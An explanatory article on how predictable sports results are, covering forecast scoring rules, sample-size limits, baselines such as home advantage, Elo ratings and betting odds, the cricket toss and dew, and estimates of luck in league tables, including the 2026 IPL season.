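# How predictable are sports results? Base rates, home advantage, the cricket toss and the limits of machine-learning forecasts

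## What does it mean to predict a match, and how is a forecast scored?

Predicting a match means using information about two sides and the conditions they play in to estimate which will win. Bookmakers do this to set odds, and gamblers do it to look for odds that bookmakers have got wrong. A growing number of researchers also predict matches, some of them with machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in past examples instead of following hand-written rules. *The Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Results in Team Sport* (Bunker and Susnjak, 2019) dates the first study to use machine learning to 1996 and reviews 31 papers published between then and 2019.

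A pre-match forecast uses only information available before play starts. An in-play forecast also uses the score so far, which makes prediction much easier because a side with a big lead near the end usually wins. A high success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the forecasts were made.

Cricket illustrates the difficulties of predicting a match unusually well. Matches last from three hours to five days, the captain who wins a coin toss just before play chooses whether to bat or field first, and the playing surface can change during the match.

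### Cricket in brief

In cricket, two sides of eleven take turns to bat, and each turn is called an innings. Two batters are in at a time, one at each end of the pitch, a strip of turf 22 yards long. They score runs by running from end to end or by hitting the ball over the boundary. The other side bowls at them in overs of six balls and tries to get them out. Each dismissal is called a wicket. The innings ends after ten wickets, because the last batter has no partner.

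In cricket, the side with more runs wins. Under MCC's *The Laws of Cricket* (2026), on which every competition bases its own regulations, a side that wins batting last wins by the number of wickets it has left, and a side that wins bowling last wins by runs. Cricket therefore has no single measure of winning margin comparable to goal difference.

International cricket has three formats, described in *The Three Formats of Cricket* by the International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's world governing body.

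| Format | Innings per side | Length | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Two | Up to five days | Win, draw, tie |
| One-day international (ODI) | One, of 50 overs | One day | Win, tie, no result |
| Twenty20 (T20) | One, of 20 overs | About three hours | Win, tie, no result |

A tie in cricket, unlike a draw, requires level scores with every innings complete, and it is rare. Under the ICC's *Men's Test Match Clause 16*, a Test that ends in neither a win nor a tie is a draw, so a side can be hundreds of runs ahead when time runs out and still not win. The ICC's *Men's ODI Match Clause 16* has no draw, only a "no result", typically because of rain. Forecasters therefore have three outcomes to predict in Tests, as in football, but in practice only two in one-day or T20 cricket.

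In cricket, the captains toss a coin between 30 and 15 minutes before the start, and the winner chooses to bat or field first. Forecasts made the night before and ten minutes before play are both pre-match forecasts, but only the later one can use the result of the toss. Winning the toss could be an advantage because the two sides do not always bat in the same conditions, but whether it helps much has to be tested with match data.

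One reason is that the pitch wears. The ball keeps landing on the same strip, bowlers' spikes scuff it and the sun dries it, so a spin bowler's deliveries turn (change direction on landing) more sharply. Under the *Pitch Regulations* (2025) of the ECB, English cricket's governing body, referees should expect a pitch in a match of three days or more to turn steadily more as the match progresses, and perhaps to bounce less evenly. In limited-overs matches, where each side has a fixed number of overs, the pitch should stay dry, firm and true throughout.

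Pitch wear tends to hurt the side that bats last, but dew tends to hurt the side that bowls last because it makes the ball slippery. Dew forms at night as the ground cools by radiating heat, according to National Geographic's *Dew*. In ESPNcricinfo's *Bowling with a wet ball*, the former India bowler Ajit Agarkar compared it to bowling with a wet bar of soap and said that it gets worse as the game goes on. A T20 match gives the pitch little time to wear, but an evening start gives dew plenty of time to form.

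Most cricket prediction studies use the Indian Premier League (IPL), a T20 league of ten teams. According to Rajasthan Royals (2026), one of the ten, each team played 14 league matches in the 2026 season, meeting four opponents once and the other five twice. A win earned two points, and an abandoned match earned each side one. The top four went on to playoffs, in which the first two had a second chance if they lost their opening match. Outlook India's *IPL 2026 Match Rules And Playing Conditions Explained* says that after a tie, each side plays an extra over, called a Super Over, and the teams repeat this until one of them wins, weather and time permitting.

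This league defines "home" more loosely than most. In March 2026 the IPL (2026) announced that three of the ten teams would each split their seven home matches between two grounds. Royal Challengers Bengaluru, for instance, had five in Bengaluru and two in Raipur, which is in another state.

### A pick and a probability

A forecast can be a pick, such as "Mumbai will win", or a probability, such as "Mumbai have a 60% chance of winning". The probability carries more information. Anyone can turn it into a pick by taking the side above 50%, but nobody can recover the probability from a pick, which is the same whether the forecaster was 51% or 95% confident. A gambler who would get back 1.5 times the stake, for example, needs a chance of winning above two in three to profit on average, and cannot tell from a pick whether the chance is that high.

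A single match almost never proves a probability forecast wrong. A side with a 60% chance of winning should fail to win about four times in ten. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many matches and a rule for scoring the forecasts.

The simplest rule is accuracy, the share of matches in which the side with the higher forecast probability won:

accuracy = correct picks ÷ all matches

Bunker and Susnjak used accuracy as the main measure in their review, but warned that a given accuracy is harder to reach when there are more possible outcomes. One study they reviewed predicted home win, draw or away win for the English football club Tottenham and was right 59.2% of the time. Random guessing is right a third of the time with three outcomes and half the time with two, so the same accuracy would be less impressive in the IPL, where forecasts choose between two outcomes. They therefore left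 three-outcome results out of their charts.

Accuracy ignores confidence. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does not. Write p for the forecast probability that a given side wins, o for the result (1 if it wins, 0 if it loses) and N for the number of matches. Then

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the results.

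Log loss is the main alternative:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [o × ln p + (1 − o) × ln(1 − p)]

The log loss for a match is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual winner. A forecaster who always says 50% scores ln 2, or 0.693. Log loss and the Brier score differ mostly in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to a side that loses gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a log loss of 4.6. At 100%, the log loss is infinite.

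Suppose two forecasters each pick the right side in six matches out of ten. The cautious one gives each pick a 60% chance and the bold one gives each pick 90%. The cautious forecaster's penalty is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for each correct pick and 0.6² = 0.36 for each wrong one, so the Brier score, which is the average penalty, is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24. The bold forecaster's score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33.

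| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, always 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| Bold, always 90% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.984 |
| Coin, always 50% | no pick | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The two forecasters have the same accuracy, but the bold one scores worse on both of the other measures than someone who knows nothing about cricket and says 50% each time.

A little algebra shows why. If a side's true chance of winning is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

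q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating worsens a forecaster's average score in the long run. (Log loss has the same property.) The second term depends only on the match, so no forecaster can reduce it. When q is 0.6, this term is 0.24, which is the cautious forecaster's entire score; the bold forecaster's score is higher by 0.3² = 0.09. Brier scores in an evenly matched league therefore cluster just below 0.25. If every match really is a 60–40 contest, 0.24 is the best average score anyone can expect.

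The bold forecaster's fault was poor calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for every value of p,

share of wins among sides given probability p = p

An analyst sorts the forecasts into bands, say 50 to 60% and 60 to 70%, and compares the average forecast in each band with the share of those sides that won. The cautious forecaster said 60% and was right 60% of the time, while the bold one was off by 30 percentage points.

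A useful forecaster has to be well calibrated and also separate strong chances from weak ones. Suppose a third forecaster looks at the same ten sides and gives five of them an 80% chance and the rest 40%, and four of the first five win, along with two of the others. These forecasts are as well calibrated as the cautious forecaster's, but the Brier score falls to 0.20 because they also separate the stronger chances from the weaker ones. The Brier score and log loss both reward calibration and separation.

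### How many matches does it take?

All of these scores come from a limited number of matches, and luck moves them about. For accuracy the size of the wobble is easy to work out. If a model's true accuracy is a, and matches are independent of one another, the standard error (the typical gap between observed and true accuracy) over n matches is

standard error = √(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

and an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed figure will contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

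A season of the IPL is a natural test. The 2026 season had 70 league matches and four playoff matches, as the IPL (2026) confirmed in May, which makes 74. The board's secretary, Devajit Saikia, has since said that the number will stay there, according to Sarkar (2026), in *BCCI eyes Mar 10 to May 15 IPL window amid heat concerns*. Rain took one match away, Kolkata against Punjab, which Wisden recorded as called off shortly before 11pm, so 73 had a winner. The difference is negligible here. For a model that gets 55% right over 74 matches,

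√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 74) = 0.058, and 1.96 × 0.058 = 0.113

The interval is about 11 points either way, from 44% to 66%. If a model picks 55% of winners in a season, its underlying accuracy could be worse than a coin toss or among the best in the field.

More matches help, but slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. To halve the interval takes four times as many. How many would it take to tell a model with a true accuracy of 55% from a coin? The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the model is worthless and detects the skill 80% of the time when it is real (80% power). The two requirements bring in the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84:

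n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05]²
= [(0.980 + 0.418) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 780

That is more than ten full IPL seasons, over which squads, captains and the number of teams change. Two models that forecast the same matches are somewhat easier to tell apart, because only the matches on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on one match in ten, about 310 matches are enough to detect a five-point gap.

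Published tests are often far smaller. In one early study of American football in Bunker and Susnjak's review, the model predicted 11 of 14 matches correctly in one week (78.6%), compared with 71.4% the week before, a difference of one match. Coin flips would get 11 or more of 14 right about 3% of the time, so the result is probably not pure luck, but it is weak evidence of whether the model's true accuracy is nearer 55% or 90%.

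Skill is even harder to judge when we pick out the best of many forecasters. At the 2003 Rugby World Cup, also in the review, 42 human experts predicted 48 matches and averaged 40.7 correct, while the best of them got 46. If all 42 had had the same 85% chance of being right on every match, independently of one another, the odds would have been about even that at least one would reach 46. Real experts mostly back the same favourites, which narrows the spread that luck alone produces, so the winner may well have had some skill, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

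The same caution applies to larger cricket datasets. In *Prediction of the outcome of a Twenty-20 Cricket Match*, Singhvi, Shenoy and colleagues (2022) tested ten prediction methods on 796 IPL matches, each with four arrangements of the players' past statistics. Over that many matches, random guessing will score within about 3.5 points of 50% in 95% of trials. Of the 40 accuracies they report, 35 fall within that range. The highest, 56.6%, is clearly outside it, but the best of 40 results tends to overstate a method's true accuracy somewhat. The 50% baseline is also too low if a simpler rule, such as always picking the home side, does better than guessing.

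## What win rate must a forecaster beat?

A model has skill only if it beats forecasts that anyone could make without it. Sports forecasters commonly use six such baselines. Roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, they are:

| Baseline | Information needed |
|---|---|
| A coin | None |
| The more common outcome | How often each result has occurred |
| The home side | Where the match is |
| The side with the better record | Each side's wins and losses so far |
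| A simple rating | Past results and the strength of the opposition |
| The bookmaker's favourite | The betting odds |

The order varies a little between leagues, but a model should at least predict results more accurately than always picking the home side, which requires knowing only the venue.

### The more common outcome and the home side

A football forecaster must be right more often than the one match in three that random guessing gets right, because home wins, draws and away wins are not equally common. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, counted the results of 7,220 matches over 19 seasons of Serie A, Italy's top football league. Home sides won 44.1%, away sides won 29.8% and 26.2% were draws, so someone who knew nothing about the teams could have been right 44.1% of the time by always predicting a home win.

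Pitcan was correcting an earlier study by the same author, which had compared a model's 53.0% accuracy with random guessing at 33%. That study also reported how well each of four models predicted whether the away side would win. Away sides won 60 of the 218 matches in its test data, so anyone who always predicted that they wouldn't win would have been right 72.5% of the time. The models scored 72.9%, 69.7%, 68.4% and 45.9%, which means the best one got only one more match right than that constant prediction.

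In most leagues a home win is the most common outcome, so the second and third baselines are the same. *How Often Does the Best Team Win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) gives home win rates for the four big North American leagues, and *Luck is Hard to Beat* (Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo, 2017) gives a rounded rate for Brazilian football.

| League | Period | Possible results | Home wins |
|---|---|---|---|
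| Basketball (NBA) | 2006–16 | Two | 59.5% |
| American football (NFL) | 2006–15 | Two (ties are rare) | 56.3% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 2006–16 | Two | 54.8% |
| Baseball (MLB) | 2006–16 | Two | 54.1% |
| Football, Brazil's Série A | Nine seasons | Three | About 50% |
| Football, Italy's Serie A | 2007–26 | Three | 44.1% |
| – early seasons only | 2007–13 | Three | 47.5% |
| – latest seasons only | 2023–26 | Three | 40.2% |

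The football figures are low because of draws, not because playing at home matters less. Home sides won 60% of the Serie A matches that weren't drawn, about the same as in the NBA. Draws lower every accuracy figure in football, including those of good models, because even a strong favourite has a fair chance of drawing.

The baseline can also change over time. In the Italian data, home sides won 47.5% of matches in the early seasons but 40.2% in the latest ones. The North American data end in 2016, and home win rates there may have changed since. A fair comparison therefore uses the home win rate from the seasons on which the model was tested.

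In cricket, picking the home side can be worse than tossing a coin. Kampakis and Thomas (2015), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Outcome of English County twenty over Cricket Matches*, studied the T20 competition of the 18 English counties from 2003 to 2014. Home advantage shrank over the period, and in 2004, 2012 and 2014 the visitors appeared to have the edge. (The IPL's home record is harder to read, because some teams split their home matches between two grounds.)

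### From records to ratings

Another simple rule is to pick the side that has won more of its matches. Aoki and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the weaker side wins about 45% of the time in football and baseball, and 35% in basketball and American football. Leaving draws aside, someone who always picked the stronger side would therefore be right about 55% of the time in the first two sports and 65% in the others.

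A forecaster who relies on the sides' records would do somewhat worse, because a record is only a rough guide to which side is better. A side with a 55% chance of winning each match still has a 24% chance of losing at least three of its first four. Records also don't reflect the strength of the opposition. IPL teams meet some opponents twice and others only once, so two teams with seven wins each may have had fixtures of quite different difficulty.

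Ratings deal with this by giving more credit for beating a strong side than a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each side a positive strength s, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

A side of strength 3 should beat a side of strength 2 in 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 60% of matches. A statistician estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the past results most likely.

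Home advantage is easier to add after taking logarithms. Write b for the natural logarithm of a side's strength, p for the chance that A wins and h for the value of playing at home. When A is the home side,

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b_A − b_B + h

The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is zero when p is 50%. If the teams are equally strong, h alone determines the home team's chance of winning. An h of 0.385 gives 59.5%, the NBA's home win rate, but the same h raises a 90% chance only to 93%. Home advantage therefore adds the most percentage points in close matches.

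Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, use the same model with a different scale and a rule for updating the ratings after each match. FIFA, football's world governing body, uses a version to rank national teams. If R_A and R_B are the two ratings and H is the number of points for playing at home, A's expected score at home is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A + H − R_B)/400))

Suppose A is rated 50 points higher than B and playing at home is worth 25. The total edge is 75 points, so

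E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−75/400)) = 1 ÷ 1.649 = 0.61

At home, A has a 61% chance of winning. At a neutral ground, the 50-point edge would give A a 57% chance, and at B's ground the edge would shrink to 25 points and A's chance to 54%. A home term of 25 points is fairly modest. It gives the home side a 54% chance against an equal opponent, roughly the home win rate in baseball. Matching the NBA's 59.5% would take about 67 points.

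After the match, the rating changes by

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a defeat, and K controls how fast ratings move. With K at 20, A gains 7.9 points for winning the match in the example and loses 12.1 for losing it. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Some rating systems use more than the result. The ratings in *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) change more after a big win or an important match. Adjusting for the size of a win is harder in cricket, which has no single measure of winning margin.

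In football, Elo's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, so a score of 0.64 could mean a 50% chance of winning and a 28% chance of drawing. The ratings are also estimates, so part of any gap between two teams' ratings is luck. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that for this reason the scale and home-advantage term used for ranking need adjusting before they are used for prediction. In six years of FIFA's men's rankings, the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not settled.

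Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee (2026), in *An Augmented Rating System for Test Cricket*, tested standard Elo, a simple rating system, on two cycles of the World Test Championship, a two-year competition between nine national sides. Excluding draws, Elo picked 65.5% of winners in 2021–23 and 62.1% in 2023–25. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, picked 77.6% and 62.1%. It therefore beat Elo only in the first cycle, by seven matches out of the 58 that had a winner.

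Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee also built a version of Glicko with a different scale and terms for home advantage and the toss. It had the same accuracy as ordinary Glicko in both cycles, but its probabilities were better, with a Brier score of 0.156 instead of 0.205 in the first cycle and 0.212 instead of 0.234 in the second.

### Turning odds into probabilities

Bookmakers' odds can be converted into a forecast. Decimal odds are the total return on a winning stake of 1, so a bet breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 1 divided by the odds. American bookmakers often quote money lines instead. A negative money line is the stake needed to win 100, and a positive one is the profit on a stake of 100.

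Lopez and colleagues give the example of a baseball game between the Chicago Cubs, at −127, and the Arizona Diamondbacks, at +117. The break-even chances are

Cubs: 127 ÷ (127 + 100) = 55.9%
Diamondbacks: 100 ÷ (100 + 117) = 46.1%

These add up to 102% instead of 100% because they include the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each figure by 1.02 removes the margin and leaves implied probabilities of 54.8% for the Cubs and 45.2% for the Diamondbacks.

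This method assumes that gamblers lose the same amount per pound staked on either side, on average. In many betting markets, they lose more on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern known as favourite–longshot bias. Dividing by the total then overestimates the outsider's chance and underestimates the favourite's.

The economist Hyun Song Shin developed a common alternative in the early 1990s. It assumes that some bettors have inside information and that bookmakers shorten the odds on outsiders to protect themselves. For a favourite at decimal odds of 1.10 and an outsider at 7.00, simple division gives the favourite an 86.4% chance of winning, while Shin's method gives 88.3%. For a close match like the Cubs game, the two methods give almost the same answer.

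Researchers have not settled on a best method for converting odds into probabilities. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi compared several on 90,014 football matches with odds from five bookmakers in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026). Their own method, which lowers every break-even chance by the same number of standard errors, was more accurate than the others that use only the odds for most of the bookmakers. A study that compares a model with "the odds" should therefore state how it converted them, particularly if the model's lead is small.

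### Why closing odds are hard to beat

Closing odds are the last odds available before a match starts. By then bookmakers know about injuries and team selection, and gamblers who disagreed with earlier odds have had a chance to bet against them. Those bets push the odds towards the gamblers' view. Bookmakers can also cope with situations that have almost no precedent. *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, a set of lecture notes by Whelan (2026), gives the example of football matches played without crowds during the Covid pandemic.

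In cricket, closing odds can also reflect the toss. A model that forecasts the night before has less information, so it would be fairer to compare it with the odds at that time.

Pitcan compared several of the baselines on Serie A matches from 2019 to 2026. Its rating system was a goals model, which rates each club's attack and defence separately, adds a term for home advantage and calculates the chance of every score. Pitcan refitted the model every two weeks, using only earlier matches.

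| Forecast | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three results | 33.3% by guessing | 1.099 |
| How often each result had occurred | 40.6% | 1.085 |
| Goals model | 53.4% | 0.986 |
| Closing odds | 54.8% | 0.962 |

Most of the improvement came from knowing how good the teams were. The closing odds added only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to the goals model, but they had the better probabilities in all seven seasons. (Pitcan ranked the forecasts each season by a score similar to the Brier score, which treats a draw as a smaller miss than an away win when the forecast favoured the home side.)

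Lopez and colleagues tested whether the odds are well calibrated on about 55,500 games in the four North American leagues, using the odds closest to the start of each game. They split each league's games into ten equal bands and found no gaps between implied and actual home wins larger than luck could explain in any of the four leagues.

In every league in the same paper, the average implied probability of a home win was higher than the share of games that home sides won, by 0.7 percentage points in baseball, 1.7 in ice hockey, 2.0 in basketball and 2.6 in American football. The basketball gap is unlikely to be luck, because with more than 13,000 games it is over four standard errors. The odds probably overstated home sides' chances slightly, but not by enough to make the odds easy to beat.

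In football, how well calibrated betting odds are depends on the type of bet. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, found strong favourite–longshot bias in ordinary odds on a home win, draw or away win. For the same matches, they obtained forecasts without this kind of systematic error from the odds on Asian handicap bets, which give the weaker team a head start in goals.

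Pitcan found a different weakness in the odds, which were too cautious about home wins even after being converted to probabilities with Shin's method. Their calibration slope was 1.10, where 1 means the probabilities are about as bold as they should be and a higher value means they are too cautious. The goals model was better calibrated, with a slope of 0.995, but the odds still scored better overall because they better separated likely results from unlikely ones.

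Pre-match odds may also be more reliable than some later prices. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) examines sports prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given result occurs. In all three leagues it covers, calibration became much worse as the contracts neared expiry. This is not true of every market. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) reports a calibration slope of 1.01 for in-play football prices on Betfair, an exchange where gamblers bet against one another.

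### How often the favourite wins, and what 58% is worth

If odds are well calibrated, favourites should win a share of matches equal to their average implied probability. They therefore win more often in leagues with many mismatches than in even ones. Aoki and colleagues quote round figures from a popular book on statistics: favourites win about half the time in football, 60% in baseball and 70% in basketball and American football.

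The football figure varies between competitions. Closing odds correctly predicted 54.8% of results in Serie A, but 63.5% of those in the 104-match 2026 World Cup, according to *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026). National teams may be less evenly matched than Italian clubs, but the difference could also be chance, because the World Cup had so few matches that its 95% interval runs from 54% to 73%.

The evidence for T20 cricket is limited. Kampakis and Thomas compared their best model with the bookmakers' favourites in English county matches from 2011 to 2014 and found that the model picked the winner more often. The model's accuracy was about 64%, so the favourites presumably won less often than that. The IPL has different teams and a different betting market, so its favourites could do better or worse.

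Suppose a model picks 58% of winners over enough matches to rule out luck. Its value depends on the league:

| League | Always pick the home side | Bookmaker's favourite | A model with 58% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, Serie A, 2019–26 | 40.6% | 54.8% | Better than the closing odds |
| Baseball | 54.1% | About 60% | Better than the home side, slightly worse than the favourite |
| American football | 56.3% | About 70% | Barely better than the home side |
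| Basketball | 59.5% | About 70% | Worse than the home side |

Predicting 58% of results correctly would be extraordinary in Serie A, but in the NBA it would be worse than always picking the home team. The basketball models in Bunker and Susnjak's review had accuracies of 67% to 83%, while two of the three ice hockey models reached only 59% and 60.3%. The third reported 91.8%, which is hard to believe in such an even league. Basketball is easier to predict, so its higher accuracies don't necessarily reflect better methods.

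In English T20 cricket, a forecaster who picked 58% of winners would do better than random guessing but worse than a fairly simple model. Kampakis and Thomas reached 62.6% with two team statistics, and adding information about individual players raised that only to 64.0%.

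## How much of a result is left to chance?

Player information may have improved Kampakis and Thomas's model so little because the data weren't good enough, or because there was little left to predict. Which explanation is right depends partly on how close the matches were, because even someone who knew each side's exact chance of winning would often pick the loser in a close match.

### The best possible forecast

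Let p be the true chance that side A beats side B in a match that cannot end in a draw. Picking A is right with probability p, and picking B is right with probability 1 − p. The best pick is the likelier winner, so over many matches

best possible accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

where max means the larger of the two numbers. The same rule works with three or more outcomes. As *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) shows, always choosing the most probable outcome gives the highest accuracy anyone can reach.

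The Brier score has a limit too. Someone who knows p makes no forecast error, which leaves only the part of the expected score that no forecaster can reduce:

best possible Brier score = average of p(1 − p)

Suppose p varies evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 across the matches in a league. The favourite's chance then varies evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, so a forecaster who knows every true probability is right 60% of the time. The best possible Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), or equivalently of 0.25 − (p − 0.5)². The average of (p − 0.5)² over this range is 0.2² ÷ 3 = 0.013, so the best possible score is 0.25 − 0.013 = 0.237.

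| True chances vary evenly between | Best possible accuracy | Best possible Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 55% | 0.247 |
| 30% and 70% | 60% | 0.237 |
| 20% and 80% | 65% | 0.220 |
| 10% and 90% | 70% | 0.197 |

Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so in the 30–70% league perfect knowledge improves the Brier score by only about 5%.

These limits apply to long-run averages, so a forecaster can beat them for a while by luck. In a 74-match season of the 30–70% league, a forecaster who knew each team's true chance of winning every match would still pick 50% of the winners or fewer about one season in twenty, and would pick 70% or more about as often. One season at 70% therefore doesn't show that the ceiling is above 60%.

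A more complex model cannot raise the limit on how accurate a forecast can be with the available information. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) proves this for log loss. Extra complexity can at best bring a forecast closer to the true probabilities given that information, and some loss remains even when the forecast matches them exactly.

Nobody knows each side's true chance of winning a real match, so researchers estimate the role of chance indirectly. They have counted upsets, compared league tables with what luck alone would produce, and worked backwards from betting odds.

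### Counting upsets

Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner (2006), in *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, studied more than 300,000 matches in five leagues. They worked out the standings before each match and counted how often the side with the worse record won (an upset). They counted a draw as half an upset and left out matches between sides with equal records or no record.

| League | Period | Matches | Upset frequency | Estimate from final tables |
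|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, England's top division | 1888–2005 | 43,350 | 45.2% | 45.9% |
| Baseball (MLB) | 1901–2005 | 163,720 | 44.1% | 41.3% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 1917–2004 | 39,563 | 41.4% | 38.3% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 1946–2005 | 43,254 | 36.5% | 31.6% |
| American football (NFL) | 1922–2004 | 11,770 | 36.4% | 30.9% |

About a quarter of the football matches were draws, so the side with the worse record won outright only about a third of the time.

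In a sport without draws, the upset frequency is how often a forecaster would be wrong by always picking the team with the better record. In baseball, that forecaster would have been right 55.9% of the time, so the best possible accuracy must be at least that high. It is probably higher, because a forecaster could also use better measures of team strength and account for where the game is played.

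Ben-Naim and colleagues checked whether unreliable early-season records mattered by leaving out the first half of each season, which changed the upset frequencies by less than 0.7 percentage points on average. This check is more reassuring for baseball than for American football, where records were still rough after half a season, only about seven matches.

The last column of the table comes from a model that needs only the final standings. All teams start equal, and in every match the side with the worse record has the same chance q of winning. If the season went on forever, the teams' winning percentages would spread evenly between q and 1 − q, with a standard deviation of

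σ = (0.5 − q) ÷ √3

Real seasons are much shorter, so Ben-Naim and colleagues simulated seasons of realistic length and looked for the q that best reproduced the actual tables. The estimates are close for football and baseball but about five percentage points too low for basketball and American football. One possible reason is that the model uses the same q for every match, whereas a top side should beat the bottom side more often than it beats the runner-up. This matters more in uneven leagues.

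Upset frequencies also change over time. American football became much less predictable over the 40 years before the study, while English football became more predictable over the 60 years before it. The century-long averages are therefore only a rough guide to either league today.

### Comparing a league table with luck

Final tables are tricky to interpret because luck alone spreads teams out, especially in a short season. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) attributes much of the wide spread of records in American football to its 16-game season.

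Aoki and colleagues subtract the part of the spread that luck would produce. Their skill coefficient is

φ = (s² − σ²) ÷ s²

where s² is the observed variance of the teams' points totals and σ² is the variance they would have if every team were equally good. For σ², they use the league's own rates of home wins, draws and away wins, so home advantage doesn't count as skill. A φ near 0 means the table looks like the work of luck, and a φ near 1 means that luck explains little of the spread. It can also be negative, if the teams finish closer together than luck would normally leave them.

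Even with equal teams, φ is almost never exactly 0. Aoki and colleagues therefore simulated each season many times with equal teams and found the range that contained 95% of the simulated φ values. If the real φ was inside that range, they classified the season as consistent with luck alone.

When φ was above the range, they tested how many teams were responsible. They removed the team whose points total was furthest from the average, along with all its matches, then recalculated φ and repeated the process until the rest of the league was consistent with luck. They applied both tests to 1,503 seasons of 198 leagues, covering 270,713 matches between 2007 and 2016.

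| Sport | Leagues | Seasons | Seasons consistent with luck alone | Teams to remove, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 42 | 310 | None | 50% |
| Volleyball | 51 | 328 | 0.6% | 40% |
| Football | 80 | 631 | 7.1% | 19% |
| Handball | 25 | 234 | 18.0% | 14% |

In Spain's top football division, an average of 3.2 of the 20 teams had to be removed, including Real Madrid in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the order of the remaining teams is essentially random. That conclusion is too strong, since removing teams because of their results will shrink the spread even if the remaining teams differ in skill. It also leaves fewer teams and matches, which makes any remaining differences harder to detect. The result does show that a few dominant clubs account for much of the visible skill gap in Spanish football.

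The lowest φ in the data, −1.93, comes from the 2014–15 season of Algeria's top football division, in which all 16 teams could still win the title with four rounds left. The league had stopped for a time after a projectile thrown by fans killed a player, but Aoki and colleagues could not tell whether this was connected to the low φ.

### The 2026 IPL table

The final league table in Outlook India's *IPL 2026* (2026) lists the ten teams with 9, 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 4 and 4 wins. Counting the abandoned match between Kolkata and Punjab as half a win for each team raises Punjab from 7 to 7.5 and Kolkata from 6 to 6.5. The average is then 7, half of each team's 14 matches.

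With no skill differences, each match is a coin flip, which has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Over 14 matches,

σ² = 14 × 0.25 = 3.5

The observed variance is the average squared distance from 7:

s² = (3 × 2² + 1² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 1² + 2 × 3²) ÷ 10 = 3.25

The skill coefficient is therefore

φ = (3.25 − 3.5) ÷ 3.25 = −0.08

The teams finished slightly closer together than ten equal teams would on average. (Some statisticians would divide by nine instead of ten, which gives a variance of 3.6 and a φ of 0.03. Ten is the better choice here because the average doesn't have to be estimated: it is always half the number of matches.)

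With only ten teams, the variance differs widely from season to season, so this doesn't mean that IPL results are pure chance. If all ten teams were equal, the variance would fall between about 1 and 7 in 95% of seasons, and φ between about −2 and 0.5.

Real differences in skill can easily go undetected in a range that wide. If five of the teams would win 60% of their matches in the long run and the other five 40%, the good teams would average 1.4 wins more than 7 and the others 1.4 fewer. The expected variance would be about 5.3, with 14 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 3.4 from luck and 1.4² = 2.0 from skill. About one season in five would still produce a table as even as the one in 2026. A forecaster who knew every team's strength could pick about 60% of winners in such a league, before allowing for home advantage. The 2026 table is therefore compatible with a ceiling of 60% as well as one of 50%.

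Averaging the variance over about ten seasons would usually be enough to tell these two leagues apart, even though squads change between seasons, as long as the gaps between teams stayed about the same size.

Another weakness of the coefficient is that it rises with the number of matches even if the teams stay the same, because luck partly cancels out over a long season while differences in skill keep adding up. In the imaginary league above, the length of the season doesn't change the chance of an upset in each match, but the expected variance gives a φ of about 0.34 over 14 matches, 0.76 over the 82 of an NBA season and 0.87 over the 162 of a baseball season.

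Comparing sports by their skill coefficient, φ, can put them in the wrong order. The spreads of winning percentages that Ben-Naim and colleagues report imply a φ of about 0.77 for baseball and 0.60 for American football, which would suggest that baseball involves less luck, yet upsets were clearly more common in baseball. The coefficient measures the luck in a season's table, and is a poor guide to a single match unless the analyst allows for the length of the season.

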